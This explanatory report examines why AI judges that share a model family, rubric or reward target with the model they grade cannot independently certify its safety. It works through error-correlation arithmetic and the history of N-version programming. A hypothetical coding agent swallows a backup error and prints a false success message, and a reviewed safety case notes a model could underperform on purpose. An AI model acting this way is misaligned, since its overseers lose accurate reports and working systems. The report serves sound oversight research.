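# Why AI evaluators that share a model family or reward target cannot independently certify behaviour as safe

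## How AI systems came to grade one another, and what a certificate must show

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing range of software that acts on a user's behalf. Their developers need to assess the models' behaviour during the later stages of training, which reinforce behaviour that scored well, and again before release, when someone has to decide whether a model is fit to use. An *evaluator* is anything that issues a verdict on a model's behaviour, whether a person, a program that runs a fixed test, or a model. A language model used as an evaluator is called a *judge*. It follows instructions to score an output or to choose between two. The outputs can come from another model or, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, from the judge itself.

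Developers now use AI judges in both training and testing, and often one developer builds both the judge and the model under test. In accounting, an opinion on the books is worth little when it comes from whoever kept them, so the profession has rules about an auditor's interests and relationships. Those rules do not address a further problem with AI, which is that the judge and the model under test can make the same mistake for the same reason, even when the person running the judge is honest and works for a different company. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue on these grounds that independence in AI audits cannot be a matter of people and money alone.

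### From behaviour to reward to verdict

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to fix a nightly backup that has started failing with an error message. The agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program. It can find and repair the fault, or it can add a few lines that catch the error, discard it and print "backup complete". The second change is shorter and makes the error message go away, but the company still has no backup.

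In training, the agent attempts many tasks of this kind and receives a reward, usually a number, after each one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the reward comes from a judge that reads the agent's change and approves or rejects it. If the judge approves the discarded error, training makes discarded errors slightly more common. Such an approval is a *false pass*, a verdict that accepts wrong or unsafe behaviour. In November 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, described the wider hazard, usually called reward hacking, in which a model converges on an unintended solution because it earns a high reward.

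The *reward target* is both the score that training pushes the model to raise and the standard used to assign that score. In the backup case, the score is the judge's approval, and the standard is something like "looks like a competent fix". The developer wanted working backups, but the training didn't directly reward them.

After training, the developer tests the agent for safety. A second judge reads transcripts of the agent at work and looks for deception or sabotage, much as Anthropic has a judge model score transcripts in the alignment assessment of each new Claude model. In the invented case, this second judge belongs to the agent's own *model family*, the group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. If it reaches the backup script and also takes the tidy change and the cheerful message at face value, the developer declares the agent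 safe, with two approvals on file that rest on the same mistake.

In an experiment reported in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an in-house Alibaba model wrote entire code repositories from written specifications, and simple rules removed the malformed attempts, leaving 19,050. The same model then graded these, and the team trained a smaller Qwen model on the slightly more than 9,000 that passed. The smaller model's score on a coding evaluation rose from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 when the team trained it on an equally large random sample. So a model's grades of its own work do carry information, worth about two points in this experiment. But the team used them only to choose training data, where some bad picks do little harm, and errors matter more when grades are used to declare a system safe.

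### Why developers use AI judges

The most obvious reason to use AI graders is volume. The Qwen Team also wanted to learn from how professional engineers reacted to a coding assistant in their daily work, so the engineer's reply in every round of every conversation had to be labelled as approval, rejection or neither. A Qwen judge produced 535,737 of these labels. Safety testing has the same problem. When Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model stages test scenarios and another scores the results, it explained that the volume and complexity of possible behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand.

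Even where an ordinary program could settle the question, running it can take a lot of work. To run a software project's tests, for example, someone has to rebuild the project's environment, one repository at a time. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, avoid this work with an AI verifier that explores the repository and judges a change without executing it. They use its verdicts both to select training examples and as the reward. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes such signals as lightweight but sometimes less reliable, and prone to shallow cues. The false "backup complete" is one such cue, and running the backup would have exposed it.

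Some qualities of an answer are hard for most people to check at all, such as whether an answer about a war is balanced or leans on poor sources. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) described a judge for AI-written answers about the news. They interviewed senior experts, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and tuned the judge until it reproduced expert labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the expert-guided judge, built with Claude, scored 0.79 at spotting the sources that experts considered bad. A Claude agent that had to devise its own standard scored 0.03, so general capability alone did not supply the standard. The researchers also note that two models may agree that an answer is balanced when a domain expert would disagree with both.

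The Qwen Team describes the trade-offs among three ways to grade coding work. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Human experts can assess more of it, but there are never enough of them. AI judges also take few resources to run and capture much of the user's intent, but a model that keeps optimizing against a judge learns to exploit it.

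### What an evaluator can share with the model it grades

A judge's model family, instructions and reward target matter more for whether it will catch a fault than whether it is a separate program or run by a different team, though people often call a judge "independent" on the basis of its program or team. A judge can share a model family with the system it grades, for example, but have different instructions or a different reward target.

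An agent and a judge from the same model family have shared origins. If both learned from code full of programs that quietly ignore errors, both may treat that habit as normal. Researchers have also measured *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own or its family's output higher than the quality warrants. Judges can be lenient for other reasons too. The Qwen Team found a Qwen judge excusing failed tests because it judged the program's alternative behaviour acceptable, but the programs in that trial came from several companies' models, so the leniency extended to other families' output.

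An evaluator's written instructions include a *rubric*, the list of criteria it applies. Suppose the rubric used in training covers whether a change is small, readable and well explained, but not whether a backup exists. If the safety team reuses that rubric, even a rival company's judge that follows it faithfully will pass a bad change that meets those criteria but has no backup.

The reward target is distinct from the rubric, and an agent and its judge can share either without the other. If a developer gives the same written principles to the agent as guidance and to the judge as criteria, but never turns the judge's score into a reward, the two share instructions but no reward target. Or a tester might write a new rubric and use an unrelated model as the judge, but still in effect ask whether a reviewer would approve the change, which is what training rewarded the agent for achieving.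 In practice, agent and judge often share both. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the same version of GPT-4o, with the same grading template, supplied the reward in training on factual questions and later graded the model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions. The paper warns that a weaker judge can mark long, wrong answers as correct and so mislead the model in training. The design has one strong protection, which is that the template includes the known right answer, so the judge only has to compare.

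Ghanem and Al-Bander consider more than the model family. They call the shared machinery the "substrate", which includes the base model, the data that shaped its behaviour, its tools, its safety filters and the computers that host it. If an agent and its judge read the same log through the same faulty connector, both receive the same wrong record, even if different developers built them.

Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when several components fail at once because of something they share. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of such events in power plants, and NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* counts an event only if the components failed within a limited period and through "a single shared cause and coupling mechanism". Two pumps that seize in the same week because of one bad batch of lubricant would qualify, unlike two that wear out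 in different decades. The agent and its judge resemble the pumps that seize together, because the same defect that makes the agent err also disables the judge meant to catch the error.

Two quantities describe how serious this problem is. *Error correlation* is how much more often two evaluators err on the same cases than would be expected by chance, given their separate error rates. The *effective number of evaluators* is how many fully independent evaluators would provide as much information as a given correlated panel. For example, a panel of nine evaluators that always err on the same cases has an effective number of one.

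The sharing also extends beyond any single pair. The models, judges, datasets and users whose outputs feed one another's training and testing form an *ecology*. In the Qwen experiment, a small example of such an ecology, a model wrote and graded code, and the code it approved was used to train another model.

### A fail, a pass and a certificate

If the related judge rejects the backup change and points to the lines that discard the error, anyone can open the file and read them, or try to restore a document from last night's backup. The judge's relation to the system it grades hardly matters, because people can check the fault without trusting the judge. If the complaint is wrong, checking it wastes some time. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Petri. It calls individual findings of concerning behaviour informative regardless of the summary scores, but concedes that using current AI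 systems as auditors places "fundamental limits" on the tests.

A pass means only that the evaluator looked and found no fault, so its value depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a fault if there was one. Dijkstra made the underlying argument about ordinary computing decades ago, in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, and he asked how anyone could know that it multiplied correctly. Trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years, and any feasible sample leaves whole classes of critical cases untested. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...".

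A safety certificate can require less than the certainty Dijkstra wanted. *Certifying* a model means giving someone who does not trust the developer sound reason to believe that harmful behaviour is rarer than a stated level. Sampling can support such a claim. If an agent misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 random tasks is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. Seeing none in 1,000 tasks is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, provided the tasks resemble real use and every verdict is right.

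The bound depends on that last condition. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of the misbehaviour it is shown. Visible failures then occur at the rate $p(1-m)$, so the same clean run bounds $p$ only at $0.3\%/(1-m)$. If the judge misses nine cases in ten, the bound rises to 3%. If it misses every discarded error because it learned the same habit as the agent, the run puts no bound on discarded errors, and a million more tasks would not help. The developer cannot estimate $m$ from the judge's own verdicts and needs cases where something else has established the truth.

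A *reference check* tests the property itself, for example by running the code or comparing an output with a known answer, and uses a test that played no part in training. For a backup, it means restoring a file. The Qwen Team compared judges' scores with a benchmark's own test suites and found that repositories a judge had marked as passing averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the tests. Judges built on Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek models all passed broken code, with nearly the same average, and the repositories came from six developers, so kinship between models cannot be the main explanation.

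Reference checks also have limits. A project's tests miss inputs that nobody thought of. A formal verifier, a program that proves properties of other programs, covers all inputs, but it checks only against a written specification. The agent's trick would satisfy a specification that required just the words "backup complete". *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains an agent against such a verifier but still grades its final repairs with withheld tests.

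Certifying safety is harder than ordinary quality control. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) observes that performance evaluations usually concern the average case, for which a representative sample is enough, whereas safety evaluations concern the worst case and behaviour under attack, and must look for misbehaviour everywhere. A 0.3% bound on ordinary tasks is little evidence of how a system will behave on the one task in a million that an attacker has designed.

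Existing definitions of certification do not cover whether an evaluator shares a model family or reward target with the system it evaluates. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the standard wording, "third-party attestation", and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines independence as the freedom of a person or organisation from the control of another. An outside firm with no stake in the result would meet both definitions even if it used the agent's sister model as its judge and the developer's own rubric.

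Adding more tests does not automatically close the gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its overseers. The outside reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured the same ability, which was noticing that the model had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They also found the argument circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have had the means and the incentive to underperform on those tests, so a poor score was evidence that the model lacked the ability only if one already assumed that it did.

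## The arithmetic of shared errors: what a second pass is worth

A developer who wants more assurance than one passed evaluation gives will usually run another. The second pass adds a lot of assurance if the second evaluator catches most of what the first one missed, but very little if it tends to miss the same things.

### Two evaluators

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. Evaluator A passes every safe system and wrongly passes one in ten unsafe systems. Then 910 systems pass, 10 of them unsafe, so a system with one pass has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe, down from 10% before the evaluation.

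Evaluator B has the same error rates as A. If B's misses are independent of A's, B lets through one of the ten unsafe systems that A passed, and a system that passes both is unsafe with probability 1/901, or 0.11%. If B misses exactly the systems that A misses, all ten get through and the second pass adds no evidence of safety.

The cases in between depend on the error correlation, $r$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of unsafe systems that A and B wrongly pass. Let $M_A$ equal 1 when A gives an unsafe system a false pass and 0 when it doesn't, and define $M_B$ in the same way. The average of $M_A M_B$ is then the probability that both give a false pass, and the covariance of the two variables is that probability minus $p_A p_B$. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.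 Rearranging gives

$$\Pr[\text{both give a false pass}] = p_A p_B + r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ in the example, this comes to $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$. On average, 5.5 of the 100 unsafe systems get past both evaluators, so a system that passes both has a 0.61% chance (5.5/905.5) of being unsafe. The second pass cuts the risk by slightly less than half, whereas an independent one would have cut it to a tenth.

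B still catches 90% of unsafe systems overall, but only 45% of the ones A missed. The second figure matters even more when A is the agent itself, because a fault reaches the evaluator only if the agent failed to notice it. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to an agent and its auditor. In one illustrative calculation, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses come from causes it shares with the agent, a figure they did not measure. An auditor that catches 90% of faults in general would then catch only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed.

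The $r$ in the formula should be the correlation between the evaluators' errors on unsafe systems only. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise gives each true state its own correlation. An easy mistake is to calculate $r$ from safe and unsafe systems together. In the example, two evaluators with unrelated false passes would still show a correlation of 0.09 across all 1,000 systems, because neither ever errs on a safe one.

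When the error rates differ, $r$ can also be low despite complete dependence. Suppose B misses only 1% of unsafe systems, and A, which misses 10%, misses all of those too. Then A's pass catches nothing that B missed, yet $r$ is only 0.30, the highest value those two error rates allow.

### Larger panels

A theorem from 1785 supports the hope that more evaluators will fix the problem. The Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. Three independent jurors who are each right 90% of the time reach the right verdict 97.2% of the time, and nine do so 99.9% of the time. If each juror is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the verdict less reliable.

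The benefit of a majority vote depends mostly on jurors making their errors independently. The majority can then outvote the few who are wrong on any given case. If jurors tend to be wrong on the same cases, the majority is wrong on those cases too.

The effective number of evaluators expresses the loss as a headcount. Suppose $n$ evaluators each err with probability $p$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The share of the panel that errs on a given case has variance

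$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

A panel of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent evaluators would have variance $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r},$$

which approaches $1/r$ as the panel grows. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one household. At $r = 0.5$, two evaluators count as 1.33 and nine count as 1.8, and no panel of any size counts as more than two. When Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, they came out at about 2.2.

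The effective number describes how noisy a panel's average is. When a developer reports that every evaluator passed a behaviour, the relevant quantity is instead the chance that they are all wrong at once. At $r = 0.5$, an unlimited panel has an effective number of two, and two independent evaluators would leave a 0.11% risk in the example. The risk after every member of an unlimited panel passes the behaviour can be five times that.

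### A floor under the risk

To see why, it helps to have a model of where the correlation comes from. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow one that reliability engineers use for common-cause failures. With probability $g$, an unsafe system has a fault that every related evaluator misses, because of something they share. Otherwise each evaluator misses the fault independently, with a residual probability $q$. A single evaluator's false-pass rate is therefore

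$$p = g + (1-g)\,q,$$

and the probability that all $k$ evaluators give a false pass is

$$g + (1-g)\,q^k.$$

As $k$ grows, the second term approaches zero and $g$ does not change. Solving for the two unknowns gives $q = (1-r)\,p$ and $g = rp/(1-p+rp)$. In the example, with $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, $q$ is 5% and $g$ is 5.3%. The second evaluator lowers the risk from 1.1% to 0.61%, and the third lowers it to 0.58%, where it stays however many more the developer adds.

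A weak evaluator unrelated to A can reduce the risk slightly more than any number of related evaluators that each catch 90% of unsafe systems. Suppose the unrelated evaluator misses half of all unsafe systems and its errors are independent of A's. Together, the two let through 5% of unsafe systems, so a system that passes both is unsafe with probability 0.55%.

Engineers call the ratio $g/p$ the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. It is 53% in the example. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the expected range under IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, is roughly 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics of diverse design.

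Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that 5.3% is the highest floor that $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$ allow, and that the true floor could be anywhere from there down to zero. The common-cause model assumes that every related evaluator is certain to miss some faults, and that each misses the rest at the same low rate. A smoother model gives each fault its own probability of getting past an evaluator, with a few faults very hard to spot, many easy, and the rest in between. They fitted such a model, using a beta distribution, to a panel with $p = 0.1$ and $r$ of about 0.44. The two models gave identical probabilities of every reviewer missing a fault when there were one or two reviewers. With nine, the probability was 0.94% under the beta model and 4.64% under the common-cause model.

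The worked example behaves in the same way. The table gives the chance that a system is unsafe after every evaluator has passed it.

| Passes | Independent errors | Common cause, $r = 0.5$ | Smoothly varying difficulty, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.58% | 0.43% |
| 9 | below 0.0001% | 0.58% | 0.16% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.58% | 0 |

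Even under the smooth model, it takes nine related passes to get near what two independent passes achieve. But a developer with only two evaluators cannot tell which of the last two columns applies, because those columns first differ at three evaluators.

Whether there is a hard floor depends on whether some faults defeat every related evaluator. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in text that a model reads) that works on a whole model family. A floor certainly exists for that fault, but we can only find out how high it is for unsafe behaviour in general by measuring it.

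### Separate programs that failed together

The common-cause model might suggest that removing every shared part would bring $r$ to zero. Software engineers tried something close to this in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The expense kept the method mostly within safety-critical work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

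The case for multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been heavily tested in earlier work.

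Six of the program versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, where independent failures would have produced less than one. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

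Some of the shared faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but allowed for only one of the two angles that such points can form, zero and 180 degrees. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

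Versions that share a mistake don't necessarily fail on the same inputs, though. Voting suffers when versions fail on the same input, whatever the reason. The four versions with the cosine mistake each failed because of it between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times.

Knight and Leveson claimed little beyond the statistical result. They had tested versions of one small program, written mostly by programmers with less than a year's experience outside their degrees. They said N-version programming might still be worth using, though it would be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

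A theory of why this happens was already in print. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

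$$E[\theta^2] = \bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Independent failures would give only the first term. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if difficulty varies, programs written in complete isolation will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

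The same argument applies to evaluators, with unsafe systems in place of inputs. Suppose one unsafe system in ten has a subtle fault that each evaluator misses 55% of the time, and evaluators miss the faults in the rest 5% of the time. Each evaluator then has a 10% false-pass rate, and any two have an error correlation of 0.25, even if one is a language model and the other is a person who has never seen one. Changing vendors would not remove the part of $r$ that comes from difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this point. Their common-cause model sets the correlation to zero when two evaluators share no components, but they call that an assumption of the model, not a fact about reviewers.

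Small differences in failure rates between inputs can greatly increase the number of program versions needed for a reliable majority vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input made more than 10% of programs fail, and the average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. Getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. They also found cases where adding versions made the system worse. If 60% of programmers get some input wrong, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

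*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) shows that, in theory, two versions can fail together less often than independent ones. It models versions built by deliberately different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate then differs from the independent case by the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same result for hardware. For AI evaluation, this supports pairing methods that have difficulty with different cases, such as a judge that reads transcripts and a program that tries to restore the backup. Pairing two judges that read the same transcript is much less likely to provide this benefit.

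Diversity can also decrease. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

We can know that failures are not independent without knowing how dependent they are. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and concluded that the level of dependence is hard to assess. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates aircraft software has to meet.

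### What pairwise correlations leave open

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a short proof that even the exact error rate of every member and the exact correlation of every pair can't capture it. The mathematics is classical, as Chen says, but it applies to panels of models.

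For three evaluators, let $q_j$ be the probability that exactly $j$ err, with each evaluator equally likely to be among those that do. Each evaluator's error rate is $\frac{1}{3}(q_1 + 2q_2 + 3q_3)$, and the probability that any given two err together is $\frac{1}{3}(q_2 + 3q_3)$. These two values determine everything that can be learned from the evaluators singly or in pairs. Fixing them and requiring $q_0$ to $q_3$ to sum to 1 gives three equations in four unknowns, so one quantity is free to vary. Chen gives two solutions, shown here beside the independent case.

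| Evaluators in error | Chen's first panel | Chen's second panel | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| One | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Two | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In all three panels, each evaluator errs half the time and each pair errs together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the first panel is never unanimously wrong, and the second is unanimously wrong in a quarter of cases, twice the rate for independent evaluators. Adding members that err independently extends the example to larger panels of any size. So no formula based on pairwise correlations can recover the all-wrong rate, which Chen calls $\beta$.

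Chen's bound applies to any system that answers by picking one of its members' answers, whether by a vote, by a router that sends each question to one model, or by a cascade that tries a cheap model first. When every member is wrong, the system is wrong too, so if this happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, the system's accuracy is at most $1-\beta$. A perfect selector, right whenever at least one member is, would reach that ceiling. If the best single member has accuracy $a$, combining models can therefore add at most $(1-\beta)-a$, which is the share of questions the best member gets wrong minus the share every member gets wrong.

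The rate $\beta$ is something one can count. Ask all the members $n$ randomly drawn questions with known answers, and let $K$ be the number that all of them get wrong. $K$ follows a binomial distribution, so the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit $\beta_{\text{lo}}$, the value of $\beta$ at which $K$ or more all-wrong questions would turn up with only some small probability $\delta$. With confidence at least $1-\delta$, no selection rule can improve on the best member by more than

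$$(1-\beta_{\text{lo}}) - a.$$

Chen wants to know whether combining models is worth paying for, so the lower limit on how often models fail together is the useful one. Someone certifying safety needs the upper limit from the same count, because the concern is that evaluators fail together more often than the sample showed. The ceiling also applies to certification, because if every evaluator on a panel passes an unsafe system, no weighting of their votes will produce a fail.

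Chen measured $\beta$ on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model scored 83.6%, so even at the low end of the interval, no vote or router over the whole pool could have beaten it by more than about 13 points.

Pairwise data would have underpredicted the 5.2% all-wrong rate. Chen used a standard statistical model in which each model has a hidden score on every question, partly shared with the other models, and errs when the score crosses a threshold. The correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the resulting right-or-wrong marks, here 0.78 against 0.53. An earlier version of the analysis confused the two correlations and found all-wrong events 32 times as common as predicted. With the correct conversion, the prediction is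 2.1%, and the observed rate is about 2.5 times that (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair of models its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%.

The shortfall also grows steadily with panel size, starting from zero for random pairs of models, where the prediction is necessarily exact. A common-cause component would produce this pattern, because it keeps the all-wrong rate above zero as panels grow, whereas under the hidden-score model the rate falls towards zero. Chen found the same pattern on harder mathematics problems, where all 67 models failed on 13 of 298, and on competitive programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63. These counts are small, and a few wrong answer keys would look just like shared failures. Chen guarded against this for the programming problems by keeping only those where the grader accepted a known correct solution.

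On multiple-choice questions, however, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer to each of 130 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Chen then put the questions to 18 models without the answer options. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions that had a full set of graded answers. The format matters a great deal, probably because some model in a large pool will guess the right option. Five AI judges with access to the correct answers graded the responses, and the count of 10 depends on how their votes are combined. It falls to 3 if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 19 if all five must approve.

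Judges can share errors even when they choose from a few fixed labels, as in a pass-or-fail verdict, rather than answer an open question. Kohli's nine judges chose among three labels, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Their average error rate was 32% and their average correlation was 0.39. With these figures, the formulas above predict about 160 all-wrong items under the common-cause model and about 47 under smoothly varying difficulty. For that panel, the smooth model is close and the common-cause floor is much too high. Chen's excess also appears mainly in large pools. A developer with a handful of judges should probably treat the common-cause figure as a worst case and the independence figure as wrong.

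Direct measurement avoids choosing between the models, but it needs unsafe systems that someone has identified by other means. In the worked example, two independent evaluators would both pass 1% of unsafe systems. To show with 95% confidence that a panel's unanimous pass rate is below that, a developer would need to test it on about 300 unsafe systems and see no unanimous passes. Those systems would also have to resemble the unsafe systems that the panel will evaluate in use, which is hard to arrange because a fault that every available evaluator misses is unlikely to be in a collection of known faults.

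## How often language models make the same mistakes

How much a second evaluation adds depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the first, which has to be measured. Most measurements so far come from tasks with known correct answers.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. Two of its datasets came from public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042.

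Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. Helm questions have three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, so the chance rate there is 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance would predict.

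Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, though, because question writers include tempting wrong options that even two strangers might both choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right. Flawed questions add a little more agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer. The paper attributes such agreement to faults in the test, though it considers these faults exceptional.

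Models that shared a developer or base architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. On HuggingFace, two unrelated models of average accuracy did so about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average models. By these estimates, a strong agent would share more wrong answers with a strong judge from another company than with an average judge from its own.

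Company names can also be a poor guide to a model's origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

None of these percentages can be used as $r$ in the formula for two evaluators. The only wrong pass-or-fail verdict on an unsafe system is a pass, so two evaluators that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is how often they are both wrong about the same system.

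### Overlap beyond what accuracy predicts

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both whether two models err on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answers. It extends an older one called error consistency, which starts from the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$. Two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and independent errors would reach

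$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 82% of questions. Two that are each right half the time would agree on 50%. Error consistency is the observed agreement above this expected level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, $(c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c_{\text{exp}})$.

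Goel and colleagues made two changes. They count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they use the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A model split 51 to 49 between two options and another split 49 to 51 have different top choices but nearly the same view. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, the observed agreement over a set of questions $D$ is

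$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

which is how often the two would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For the agreement expected by chance, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose that each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If question $x$ has $n_x$ options, then

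$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x-1}.$$

The similarity score then has the same form as before:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. Suppose two models always put all their probability on one option and are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Their expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 65%. If they actually give the same answer 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

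The chance level assumes that every question is equally hard for an independent model, so differences in difficulty raise $\kappa_p$ just as they raise $r$.

Goel and colleagues used the similarity score to test whether judge models mark similar models more leniently. They asked 39 models the same 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

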